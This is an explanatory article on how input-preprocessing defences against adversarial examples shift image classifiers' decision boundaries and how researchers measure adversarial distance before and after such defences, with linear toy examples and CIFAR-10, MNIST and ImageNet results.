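# Decision boundaries under input preprocessing: measuring whether a defence makes a classifier robust or only moves its boundary

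## What does a preprocessing defence do to a classifier's decision boundary?

A preprocessing defence alters an input before a classifier receives it, for example by compressing an image, blurring it, rounding its pixel values or adding noise. It is meant to protect the classifier from adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has changed very slightly so that the classifier mislabels them. Most research on these defences concerns image classifiers.

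Adversarial inputs were a problem before deep learning. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace the problem to 2004, when researchers showed that changing a few well-chosen words could get a spam email past a linear filter while keeping the message readable. It drew wide attention from 2014, after Szegedy and colleagues fooled deep networks for object recognition with changes that people could not see. Many defences followed, and stronger attacks broke most of them. Preprocessing remains appealing because it doesn't require changing the classifier. *Dithering Defense* (2026) points out that retraining a very large vision model to resist attacks costs too much, whereas anyone can put a transformation in front of a trained model.

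Whether the transformation helps is a question about geometry, and it needs a few definitions first.

### Scores, labels and distances

A classifier with ten classes computes ten scores, called logits, for each image and predicts the class with the highest score. The logit margin is the score of the true class minus the highest other score, so it is positive when the classifier is right.

An image is a list of numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. A classifier divides this 3,072-dimensional space into regions with different labels. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) defines the decision boundary as the place where those regions meet. At a point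 on the boundary, the classifier's top two classes have equal scores, so a tiny change to the image can alter its label.

The adversarial distance of an image is the size of the smallest change that alters the label the classifier gives it. The logit margin doesn't measure this distance, because multiplying all ten logits by a hundred makes the margin a hundred times larger without changing any image's label or moving the boundary.

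The size of a change is commonly measured in one of two norms. The L2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number. An attacker's perturbation budget is the largest change allowed in a stated norm. For CIFAR-10, the usual budgets are those that *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adopted for its public leaderboard: 8/255 in L-infinity or 0.5 in L2, with colour values scaled to run from 0 to 1. Since a colour value has 256 possible levels, the L-infinity budget lets the attacker move each of an image's 3,072 values up or down by as much as 8 levels. Moving them all by 8 levels gives a change with an L2 length of about 1.74, far over the L2 budget. The L2 budget allows the attacker to move a single value by half its range, which the L-infinity budget forbids.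 Because each budget allows changes that the other forbids, a claim of robustness means little unless it states the norm and the budget.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why a change of only 8 levels out of 255 can matter. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n inputs, and the attacker moves each input by ε in whichever direction raises the sum. The score then rises by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. Each input moves by only ε, but the total grows with n, which is in the thousands. Random noise of the same size changes the score far less because its effects mostly cancel. Real networks behave in much the same way. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report that the boundary is usually far from an image in random directions and very close in a few special ones.

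### How researchers look for the boundary

Nobody can compute adversarial distances exactly for a large network, so researchers attack it and see what happens. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, is the cheapest attack. It computes the gradient of the loss (the measure of error used in training) with respect to the input, and then moves every input value by the whole budget in the direction that increases the loss:

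x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind. It recomputes the gradient after each step and moves the image back within the budget if the step took it outside.

Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack, the standard test suite, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It combines two versions of PGD that set their own step sizes, FAB, which searches for the smallest change that crosses the boundary, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 published classifiers and cut the reported robust accuracy of 13 of them by more than 10%. They proposed it as a minimal test for new defences. Testing with FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack at 8/255 is still common, for instance in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and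 Attenuation* (2026).

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every change within the budget. An attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack might succeed on images where this one failed. Likewise, a successful attack gives an upper bound on an image's adversarial distance.

The usual comparison for any defence is adversarial training, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) put into its standard form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. During training, PGD attacks the current network, which then learns from the attacked images with their correct labels. Training minimises the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y) over the weights θ, where the maximum is over all changes δ within the budget. This moves the network's own boundary. Mądry and colleagues illustrate this with a straight line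 that separates two groups of dots but cuts through the squares drawn around each dot. A boundary that goes round the squares has to be more complicated.

The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" scored 87.3% on clean images, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Under attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, it scored 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. The network and its boundary were the same in all three tests, so the scores fell only because the stronger attacks were better at finding adversarial examples.

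Adversarial training has improved a lot since then. In *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), the most robust CIFAR-10 model among RobustBench leaderboard entries up to 2024 has 93.6% accuracy on clean images and 75.28% under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy is still 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary classifier.

### Putting a step in front

The base classifier f is the network that receives the preprocessed input, and T is the preprocessing step. The defended pipeline is g(x) = f(T(x)). Terminology varies. For example, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) call f the "target model" and g the "full model" in *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*.

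If the defender adds T and changes nothing else, the boundary of f does not move, because f has the same weights and still gives any particular image the same label. But f now receives T(x) instead of the x that the attacker chooses, so the boundary that matters is that of the whole pipeline, g. The pipeline labels an image "cat" exactly when T sends that image into f's cat region, and an attack works when T sends the original and changed images to opposite sides of f's boundary.

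A toy case makes this concrete. Let the input be a single brightness value between 0 and 1, and let f answer "dark" below 0.52 and "light" above it. Now let T round the value to the nearest tenth. Everything from 0.45 up to 0.55 becomes 0.5, which f calls dark, and everything from there to 0.65 becomes 0.6, which f calls light. So f still switches at 0.52, while the pipeline switches at 0.55. (The scores jump at 0.55 instead of tying, but a tiny change there alters the label all the same.)

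Moving the boundary from 0.52 to 0.55 helps some inputs and hurts others. An input of 0.50 is now 0.05 from the boundary instead of 0.02, but an input of 0.56 is only 0.01 away instead of 0.04. Testing only the first input would make the defence look successful. An input of 0.53 changes its label even without an attacker, which is how preprocessing can reduce clean accuracy.

In practice, preprocessing can make a classifier less robust. Zhou and colleagues put denoising networks in front of CIFAR-10 classifiers that had already been adversarially trained. Against an attacker who knew both the denoiser and the classifier, the combination could be less robust than the classifier alone. They suggest this is partly because the attacker can fool the denoiser too. In their illustration, the average L1 distance (the sum of the absolute changes) between the attacked images and the originals was 7.51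 before denoising and 18.68 after.

Many defenders also retrain f on preprocessed images, which moves both boundaries because g uses f's new weights. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tested preprocessing with and without retraining on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. One of their transformations was quilting, which rebuilds an image out of small patches from clean photographs. With the original network, quilting gave correct labels for roughly 30 to 40% of attacked images. With a network trained on quilted images, it withstood 80 to 90% of the attacks.

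That is a large jump, but both tests used images from attacks on the original network, whose boundary differed from the retrained network's. When Guo and colleagues attacked the retrained networks, still without telling the attacker about the transformation, the better defences classified at most about half the images correctly, and JPEG compression and coarser rounding did poorly. Measuring the effect of T alone requires holding f fixed.

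### Four kinds of preprocessor

*FENCEBOX* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2020) divides 15 preprocessing defences into distortion, compression and added noise, while *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) uses the categories compression, transformation and dimensionality reduction. For studying decision boundaries, it is more useful to ask what a method does to two inputs that start close together.

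Rounding and compression send many neighbouring inputs to the same output. Guo and colleagues cut each colour value to 3 bits, which leaves eight possible values spaced about 36 original levels apart. A change of 8 original levels therefore usually disappears, but near a rounding threshold it can become a jump of about 36. JPEG rounds the strengths of wave patterns within small blocks of the image. Quilting has a roughly similar effect, since it replaces each patch with a close match from a fixed set.

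Filters, such as blurs, compute each pixel from the pixels around it. They shrink fine-grained differences between two images and leave broad, smooth ones nearly unchanged.

Generative purification passes the input to a model trained to produce realistic images, such as a diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise step by step. The model rebuilds the input as something more typical of its training data. This is meant to turn two nearby inputs into nearly the same realistic image, but the method does not guarantee that the image will belong to the right class.

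In randomised smoothing, the defender makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs f on them and takes the most common label. Two nearby inputs stay the same distance apart, but the distributions of their noisy copies overlap so much that the votes are almost the same. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) classifies randomised smoothing as a provable defence and purification as one supported only by experiments.

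Purification is often random too, so the same image may get different labels on different runs. Defining a single boundary then requires averaging. *Stochastic Security* (2020) defines F(x) = E[f(T(x))], the expected scores over all random outcomes of T. F is a deterministic function, so its boundary doesn't change between runs.

Many preprocessing defences do not qualify for RobustBench, the standard test. Croce and colleagues exclude classifiers whose gradients are generally zero, which rounding can cause, as well as classifiers that behave randomly or run an optimisation loop for each input. They worry that such defences make the usual attacks fail without making the classifier more robust. A high AutoAttack score for such a pipeline is weak evidence of robustness by itself.

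### Robust, shifted or hidden

When accuracy under attack rises after someone adds T, at least three things may have happened to the boundary of the pipeline:

- It is a robust boundary: adversarial distances are larger across the test set, including the smallest ones, at comparable clean accuracy.
- There has been a boundary shift: the boundary lies somewhere else, but distances have not risen across the test set. Some images gained and others lost, or the gains came at the expense of clean accuracy.
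- It is a hidden boundary: it lies close to the input, and the attack used failed to find it.

These are working definitions, not an established taxonomy. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues draw the closest distinction in the literature, between "true" robustness, which requires the boundary to be far from the data, and a "false" sense of it, where a defence stops one particular attack or conceals the weakness. They have no separate name for a boundary that has only moved.

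The conditions on a robust boundary cover the images closest to it because the average distance can increase while those images move even closer, and an attacker will pick them. The conditions also cover clean accuracy because a useless classifier that gives every image the same label has no boundary, so no attack can change its answer.

A shifted boundary can also be hidden, because a boundary is hidden only with respect to a particular attack. In the rounding example, the boundary has moved closer to the input at 0.56 and is now 0.01 away. But the output of T is flat around 0.56, so the gradient there is zero, and FGSM or PGD starting from that point has no direction to move in (a case of gradient masking). Trying a few nearby values at random would find the boundary almost immediately.

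## When is a moved boundary also a more robust one?

For a linear classifier, simple algebra gives the exact adversarial distance with and without preprocessing, so it doesn't have to be estimated with an attack. Even in this easy case, the same preprocessing step can make the distance about three times larger for one input and reduce it to about a third for another.

### Discarding a direction

Take a classifier with two classes and a single score, f(x) = w·x + b, which picks one class when the score is positive and the other when it is negative. The score changes fastest when x moves along the weight vector w, by ‖w‖ (the length of w) for each unit of L2 distance. Bringing the score to zero therefore takes a change of size

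|w·x + b| / ‖w‖

Now put a projection P in front, which keeps some directions of the input and sets the directions at right angles to them to zero. The pipeline's score is w·Px + b, which equals Pw·x + b. The pipeline is thus another linear classifier, with weights Pw, and the adversarial distance becomes

|Pw·x + b| / ‖Pw‖

The denominator can only shrink or stay the same, which pushes the boundary away. But the numerator changes too, and it can shrink faster.

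Let w = (1, 3) and b = 0, and let P keep only the first coordinate. The points (2, 0) and (0.2, 0.6) both have a score of 2, so they start 2/√10 ≈ 0.63 from the boundary. After the projection, the score is just the first coordinate, and Pw has length 1. The point (2, 0) is now 2.0 from the boundary, but (0.2, 0.6) is only 0.2 from it, because 1.8 of its score came from the coordinate that P removes. The point (−0.2, 0.6) goes from a score of 1.6 to −0.2, so it changes class even though no attacker has perturbed it.

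The first point ends up farther from the boundary because P does not change it. Whenever Px = x, the numerator stays the same and the distance is multiplied by ‖w‖/‖Pw‖, which is at least 1. If all the data lay in the directions that P keeps, discarding the other directions could never reduce an L2 distance.

Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, describe the weakness that P removes here as a tilted boundary. For two equally common classes, they show that the mean distance to a linear boundary is half the distance between the class centres, multiplied by the cosine of the angle between w and the line joining the centres. In the example, w makes an angle of about 72 degrees with the first axis. The cosine of that angle is 0.32, which reduces the distance between (2, 0) and the boundary from 2.0 to 0.63. Tanay and Griffin trained linear classifiers on MNIST, which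 contains images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. When large weights were penalised only slightly, the boundary tilted towards directions in which the digits barely vary, because this tilt fitted the last few hard-to-fit training images.

In *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017) applied principal component analysis to the same digits as a defence. The method finds the directions along which data vary most, and they kept 80 of the 784. The L2 change needed to fool a linear classifier on half the test set rose from 0.16 to 0.95, while clean accuracy fell from 91.5% to 90.64%. With changes of length 0.5, an attacker who knew about the projection fooled the classifier on 19.75% of the images, down from 99.04% without it. The attack was optimal for a linear classifier, so these gains can't come from a hidden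 boundary.

The gains do not come from the projection alone, because Bhagoji and colleagues retrained the classifier on projected digits. The gains were also smaller for neural networks. With 40 components, the change a strong attack needed to fool a small fully connected network on 90% of images rose from 1.5 to 2.16, and a convolutional network gained only slightly.

For norms other than L2, *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) gives the corresponding rule, which is that the most a bounded change can move a linear score is the budget times the dual norm of the weights after the linear map. For L-infinity, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, and a projection can make that sum larger. Suppose there are ten inputs, f uses only the first, so w = (1, 0, …, 0), and P keeps only the direction (3, 1, 1, …, 1). Then Pw has one weight of 1/2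 and nine of 1/6. Its length is 0.71, but its weights add up to 2. For a clean input along the direction that P keeps, the L2 distance rises by 41% and the L-infinity distance halves. The L-infinity distance falls because the score now depends on all ten inputs, and the attacker can change every one of them a little.

### Rounding

As in the earlier brightness example, rounding moves the boundary towards some inputs and away from others. Suppose f switches class at 0.30 and T rounds to the nearest multiple of 0.25, so the pipeline switches at 0.375. An input of 0.20 is then 0.075 farther from the boundary, and an input of 0.45 is 0.075 closer. A single threshold can't move away from inputs on one side without moving towards inputs on the other.

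The zero gradient makes that loss hard to notice. PGD from 0.45 with a budget of 0.10 fails against f because the boundary is 0.15 away. It also fails against the pipeline, but only because it has no gradient to follow. The pipeline's boundary is 0.075 away, within the budget, so the input has become vulnerable.

Rounding an image erases most small changes but magnifies the rest. A step of 0.25 is about 64 colour levels. Suppose an attacker may raise each value by 8 levels, and the values are spread evenly between the rounding thresholds. Then one value in eight crosses a threshold and jumps by 64 levels, so the average rise is 8 levels, the same as without rounding. If the classifier uses a linear score that adds up thousands of values, rounding therefore barely hinders an attacker who knows the thresholds. MNIST digits are an exception, because most of their pixels are pure black or pure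 white, far from any threshold. JPEG does not round pixel values directly, so its effect has to be tested separately.

### Shrinking every change

A guarantee for non-linear classifiers requires a different property of the preprocessing function T. The anchor point is T(x), the clean input x after preprocessing. The contraction rate of a change to the input is its size after preprocessing divided by its size before.

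Suppose that no change to x has a contraction rate above L, and that f's adversarial distance at the anchor point is r. To alter the pipeline's label, an attacker has to move the preprocessed input at least r away from the anchor point. A change of size s moves it by at most L·s. The attacker therefore needs L·s ≥ r, and the pipeline's adversarial distance is at least

r / L

With r = 0.25 and L = 0.2, r/L is 1.25. L is called a Lipschitz constant, and the argument works in any norm, as long as r and L are both measured in that norm.

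Whether 1.25 is an improvement depends on how far x was from f's boundary before preprocessing. If that distance was 0.5, preprocessing has moved the input closer to the boundary, to a distance of 0.25, but the contraction more than makes up for it. If L were 0.8 instead, the guarantee would be 0.31, which is less than 0.5 and so no evidence of a gain. The bound demonstrates an improvement only when L is smaller than the anchor's distance from f's boundary divided by the original input's distance from it.

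The bound can also be far too low. A projection never lengthens an L2 change but preserves the length of some, so L = 1. For the point (2, 0), the bound is 0.63, while the true distance is 2.0. The bound gives no guarantee for rounding, which has no finite L because an arbitrarily small change across a threshold becomes a jump of 0.25.

The condition has to hold for every change, not just on average. Suppose a preprocessor for CIFAR-10 images shrinks 3,071 of the 3,072 directions to a fifth and leaves the last one unchanged. A researcher who tests it with random changes will measure a typical contraction rate of 0.2008, and dividing 0.25 by that rate gives an estimated distance of about 1.25. But if f's boundary is 0.25 from the anchor point along the unchanged direction, the pipeline's true distance is also 0.25. An attacker will find that direction because the gradient points to it, whereas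 random changes almost never line up with it. The same caution applies to contraction measured in diffusion models.

In real networks, the distance to the decision boundary varies a good deal by direction. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports this distance within a subspace built up one direction at a time. The distance grows with each added direction, mostly over the first few. An adversarially trained network showed less variation. A preprocessor that contracts inputs along nearly every direction can therefore still miss the few that matter.

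In an early experiment, a preprocessing defence stopped most existing adversarial examples but made the classifier easier to fool with new ones. Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, trained an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input through a narrow layer and rebuilds it, to turn attacked MNIST digits back into clean ones. Placed in front of a small classifier, it cut the error on the existing adversarial examples from 99.9% to 2.3%. But when they attacked the two networks together, the average distortion needed to fool the classifier was 0.049, down from 0.084 without the autoencoder. For a convolutional network, it fell from 0.095 to 0.038. Clean error rose only slightly, from 1.8% to 2.1% for the small classifier and from 0.9% to 1.1% for the convolutional network, so neither clean accuracy nor tests with the old attacks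 revealed the loss of robustness.

Gu and Rigazio suggest that the autoencoder had blind spots because its training took no account of the classification task. It had learned to shrink one family of changes, but its training did not limit what it did to others. Gu and Rigazio had more success with a method that changes f instead of preprocessing its input. The method trains the classifier with a penalty on how strongly each layer responds to changes in its input. This raised the distortion from 0.084 to 0.107 for the small network and from 0.095 to 0.106 for the convolutional one, with clean errors of 2.3% and 1.2%.

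### Are directions off the data safe to discard?

Discarding directions is harmless in L2 when clean inputs don't vary along them, and photographs may nearly meet that condition. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and most arrangements of them look like static. Those that look like photographs may lie near a manifold, a possibly curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) used three methods to estimate the local dimension of CIFAR-10, and the estimates ranged from 9 to 32.

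In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) explain adversarial examples in terms of codimension, the difference between the dimension of the data manifold and that of the space around it. Training data determine the correct labels on the manifold but not in the surrounding space. To withstand every perturbation of size up to ε, a classifier has to be correct throughout a tube of radius ε around the manifold, and this tube has as many dimensions as the whole space. A boundary can separate the clean data perfectly and still cut through the tube. The higher the codimension, the more directions there are in which a perturbation can leave the manifold and cross the boundary. A preprocessor that returned every input to the manifold would close off these directions.

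They tested this with two concentric circles, one for each class, in spaces with more and more unused dimensions. Networks with ordinary training became steadily easier to attack as the codimension grew. The attacks also mostly pointed away from the data: at codimension 10, 97% of FGSM changes were within 10 degrees of perpendicular to the circle, compared with about 41% of random directions in a space of that size. (The corresponding 93% at codimension 500 means little, since almost every random direction there is nearly perpendicular to the circle.)

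Theorists disagree about where the sensitivity comes from. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, studied two-layer ReLU networks whose training data lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace. Training doesn't change the part of the first-layer weights perpendicular to that subspace, so it keeps its random starting values. They proved that, if enough dimensions are unused, these values allow a small change perpendicular to the data to flip the label. Starting with smaller weights or penalising large ones reduces the problem.

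Haldar and colleagues object that the leftovers become negligible if training runs to convergence. In their model, each cluster of data has a random offset in the unused directions, and the network learns to use these offsets as extra evidence about the class. They prove that the L-infinity change needed to fool such a network tends to zero as the gap in dimensions grows.

The dispute matters to a defender who wants to keep f unchanged. If the sensitivity is left over from before training, clean inputs don't use those directions, so a projection doesn't change their scores. If the network has learned to use the offsets, discarding them also changes the scores of clean inputs, as it did for (0.2, 0.6).

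The gain is limited even when clean inputs lie exactly in the subspace that P keeps. The pipeline ignores any part of a change that leaves the subspace, so a clean input's new L2 distance to the boundary is its distance to f's boundary along the subspace. This is never smaller than the old distance, but adversarial examples within the subspace remain. Melamed and colleagues saw the same division with MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions, where smaller initial weights moved the boundary away in directions perpendicular to the data's subspace but had almost no effect within it. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell cite work by Gilmer and colleagues on two concentric high-dimensional spheres, which found adversarial examples on the data manifold itself. They point out that the training data covered the spheres only thinly, but photographs probably cover their manifold thinly too.

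Real images don't meet the condition exactly either. Melamed and colleagues calculate that 98 principal components hold 90% of the variance in CIFAR-10 and 216 hold 95%. The remaining 5% is spread over more than 2,800 directions, which may still help to tell a cat from a dog despite their small variance. If the manifold is curved, no flat projection fits it, and the defender needs a trained network, which can have its own weaknesses, as the autoencoder did.

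A more recent version of the dimension argument concerns the network instead of the data. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) attributes adversarial examples to the excessive dimension of a network's "perceptual manifold", roughly the set of inputs that the network assigns to a concept. It finds that more robust networks have lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds. This gives little support to projection. If the pipeline classifies an image as a cat, it does the same for every image that differs from it only in the discarded directions, which adds dimensions to the set of images classified as cats.

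### A before-and-after test

In the two-point projection example, the mean distance to the boundary rose from 0.63 to 1.1. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues give mean distance as one of the usual definitions of robustness, and by that definition the projection made the classifier more robust, even though one of the two inputs lost two thirds of its distance. Accuracy under attack does not settle the question either, because the result depends on the attack budget. Accuracy falls from two inputs out of two to one with a budget of 0.5 but rises from none to one with a budget of 1.0, and a defender could truthfully report either result.

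A better test keeps f, the test images and the norm fixed, and finds the adversarial distance of each image twice, once for f alone and once for the pipeline. It then reports:

- how many images gained distance, how many lost it, and by how much
- the lower tail of each set of distances, such as the distance below which the closest 1% and 5% of images fall
- clean accuracy with and without T.

The boundary is more robust if the lower tail and most of the other distances rise while clean accuracy stays about the same. It has only shifted if the tail falls, or if the gains in distance disappear once the newly misclassified images are counted against them.

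Requiring a defence to move the boundary away from every image would be too strict. In *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) tracked how one step of adversarial training moves the boundary relative to individual CIFAR-10 images. Among correctly classified images within 8/255 of the boundary, it moved closer to 28.8% in one partly trained network and 29.4% in another. Adversarial training still makes networks more robust in the end, so moving the boundary closer to a minority of images doesn't disqualify a defence. But it is essential to check the lower tail of the distances, because these losses occurred among images that were already close to the boundary and most needed protection.

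The test should include clean accuracy because a preprocessor might increase distances simply by making the classifier less accurate. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found a strong negative correlation between distance and accuracy during ordinary training, with the boundary moving closer to both training and test images as accuracy rose.

Averaging distances only over correctly classified images can also make a defence look better than it is. Suppose three images have distances of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and preprocessing causes the first to be misclassified and leaves the other two unchanged. The mean rises from 0.5 to 0.7, although no image has become more robust. If misclassified images are given a distance of zero, the mean falls to 0.47. Tanay and Griffin go further and give them negative distances.

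The linear classifier of Bhagoji and colleagues does well on the parts of this test that their figures cover. Changes of length 0.5 caused it to misclassify far fewer images, and clean accuracy dropped by less than a percentage point. The figures don't show which images ended up closer to the boundary or how much of the gain came from retraining.

For neural networks, the distances in such a comparison come from attacks and are upper bounds on the true distances to the boundary. Attacks usually work well on an undefended network, so the distances measured without the preprocessing T tend to be close to the true ones. The distances measured with T are less reliable, because T may have disabled the attack, as rounding disables PGD.

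## Which measurements compare a boundary before and after a defence?

Attack distances alone are not enough to compare a boundary before and after a defence, because an attack can miss the nearest boundary. Some other measurements need no gradients, and some describe the boundary's shape instead of its distance from the input.

The projection example is a good test of all these measurements because we can calculate the correct distances with algebra. Discarding the second coordinate increased the distance to the boundary from 0.63 to 2.0 for (2, 0) and reduced it from 0.63 to 0.2 for (0.2, 0.6). A working measurement should detect both changes.

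### DeepFool and the distribution of distances

PGD starts from a fixed budget and looks for a harmful change that fits inside it. DeepFool, an attack that Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) introduced in a paper of the same name, looks for the smallest harmful change instead. It takes advantage of the exact formula for the distance to a linear boundary:

1. At the current point (at first, the original image), replace each class's score with a linear approximation based on its value and gradient there.
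2. For every other class k, compute the gap f′ₖ between its score and the score of the original class, and the difference w′ₖ between their gradients. The linearised boundary with class k is |f′ₖ| / ‖w′ₖ‖ away.
3. Choose the class whose linearised boundary is closest, and step straight onto it by adding (|f′ₖ| / ‖w′ₖ‖²) · w′ₖ.
4. If the label has not changed, start again from the new point.
5. Add up all the steps and lengthen the total by 2%, because the steps can converge on the boundary without crossing it.

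A classifier with a single input x and the score x² − 1 has a boundary at x = 1. Starting from x = 2, DeepFool's successive linear approximations reach zero at 1.25, 1.025 and 1.0003. DeepFool then lengthens the total step by 2%, which moves the point across the boundary to 0.98. It reports a distance of 1.02, while the true distance is 1.

DeepFool returns a change that alters the label, so the size of that change is an upper bound on the smallest one needed, which may be much smaller. DeepFool moves toward the boundary that appears closest from its current point, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that it isn't guaranteed to find the smallest change. On ordinary networks, it usually needed fewer than three steps. For one CIFAR-10 network, its average change was 2.3% of the image's L2 norm, compared with 12% for FGSM. FGSM is at a disadvantage in L2 because it changes every value by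 the same amount, but FGSM's changes were still three times as large in L-infinity.

A loose upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary can hide the effect of a defence. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network further on FGSM examples and measured its robustness during this training with both DeepFool and FGSM. The DeepFool measurements showed that the network first became less robust. The FGSM measurements did not show this loss and later overstated the gain.

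When DeepFool fails to find an adversarial example for an image, *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* adds Gaussian noise to the image and tries again until an attack succeeds, so that every image has a measured distance to the boundary. Leaving out the failures would bias the comparison, because if a defence made DeepFool fail on some images, its average distance would cover only the rest.

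Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues summarise a classifier by the mean of these distances, each divided by the length of its image. The whole distribution is more useful because it gives the robust accuracy at every budget. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly and whose adversarial distance exceeds the budget. The smallest distance is nearly useless for comparisons. In a study of training methods by Yang and colleagues, described below, it was almost zero for every network, because a few images always lie extremely close to the boundary. The 1st and 5th percentiles are steadier measures.

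To measure a pipeline, DeepFool must use the gradients of g, including the part that passes through T. If T rounds its input, those gradients are zero and step 2 divides by zero. If T is random, the label can flip by chance on a single run. DeepFool then stops too early, and the change it returns is no longer an upper bound on the distance to the boundary of the average scores.

A before-and-after comparison can prove that a defence brought the boundary closer to an image, but not that it moved the boundary away. Suppose f's boundary is 0.5 from an image. If DeepFool fools a deterministic pipeline with a change of 0.3, the defence has certainly brought the boundary closer. If the shortest change it finds is 0.8, the boundary may have moved away, or it may be 0.1 away in a direction DeepFool didn't try. Measured losses, like the one Gu and Rigazio found with their autoencoder, are therefore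 firm, but measured gains are provisional until stronger attacks also fail to find a shorter change.

### Distances within a frequency band

A single distance doesn't tell a defender what kind of change crosses the boundary. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, restrict the search to a subspace S, a chosen set of directions:

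d_S(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖₂ such that δ lies in S and x + δ has a different label from x

They estimate it with a version of DeepFool that can only move within S.

In the projection example, each axis can serve as a subspace. Along the first axis, f's boundary is 2 away from both points, while the pipeline's is 2 away from one and 0.2 from the other. Along the second axis, f's boundary is 0.67 away from both points, and the pipeline's is infinitely far away. Someone who measured only along the second axis would conclude that the defence is perfect and miss that it moved the boundary closer to one of the points along the first.

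For images, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues took their subspaces from the discrete cosine transform, which writes an image as a sum of wave patterns ranging from broad (low frequency) to fine (high frequency). Networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet had boundaries close to the images in the low frequencies and far from them in the high ones. For CIFAR-10, the distances were more even. When the researchers swapped the low and high frequencies of the images and trained new networks on the result, the MNIST and ImageNet distances swapped too, so they depend largely on the data and not on the network's design.

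The measured distance to the boundary depends strongly on the choice of subspace. In a synthetic test with 100 dimensions, only one direction carried class information. The median distance to the boundary was 2.5 along that direction, 27.9 within a random three-dimensional subspace and 102 within a three-dimensional subspace perpendicular to it. A random subspace contains only a small component of the informative direction, so the distances measured in it are large and similar to each other. In real networks, unlike random sets of directions, frequency bands separated directions where the boundary was close from those where it was distant.

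In an experiment close to a preprocessing defence, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues made a blurred copy of CIFAR-10 that kept only a 16-by-16 block of low frequencies out of 32 by 32. A network trained on the blurred copy had boundaries very far from the images in high-frequency directions, and its accuracy on ordinary images was only about 3 points below normal. But when they gave blurred images to a network trained on ordinary ones, as a defender does by putting this filter in front of an unchanged f, its accuracy was 27.45%.

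Such a pipeline has an infinite distance to the boundary in every band that the filter removes, whatever f is, yet it misclassifies nearly three quarters of clean images. For a filter, only the distances in the bands that T keeps are informative. The same caution applies to adversarial training, which on ImageNet raised the distances most in the high frequencies, where the boundary was already much farther away than the changes used in training.

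### Random directions and random noise

DeepFool's weak point is its reliance on gradients, and the simplest alternative is to move away from the image in a random direction until the label changes. He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, did this along 1,000 random perpendicular directions for each CIFAR-10 image. They recorded the distance at which the label first changed and the new class, then summarised each image by its minimum and median distance. This took about 70 seconds per image for an adversarially trained network.

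The method works for any deterministic T, including rounding, but the distance it measures is rarely close to the adversarial distance. He et al. checked the label at intervals of 2 colour levels in root-mean-square distance, which is the L2 distance divided by the square root of the number of values. For a CIFAR-10 image with values from 0 to 1, each interval is an L2 distance of about 0.43, nearly all of the usual budget of 0.5. An optimisation attack fooled the ordinary network with an average change of 0.82 levels, less than half an interval. Smaller intervals wouldn't help much, because the boundary is close in only a few directions and random directions rarely line up with them.

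Measuring along random directions can even make a defence appear to reduce robustness when it increases it. On MNIST, adversarial training brought the boundary closer along random directions, but the average change that the optimisation attack needed rose from 0.073 to 0.088. On CIFAR-10, both measures rose, with the average change for the attack increasing from 0.82 to 3.83.

He and colleagues also used these distances to examine a defence called region classification, which takes a majority vote over many slightly perturbed copies of the input. On CIFAR-10, it correctly labelled 71% of the images from the optimisation attack. They then designed adversarial images that keep their wrong label under slight noise, and the defence correctly labelled only 5% of those. It did better on the first set because the boundary around those images was very close in most directions, so noisy copies often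 fell back into the correct class. The boundary was farther away around the second set. However, these distances were measured for f around attacked images, so they don't give the distance from a clean image to the pipeline's boundary.

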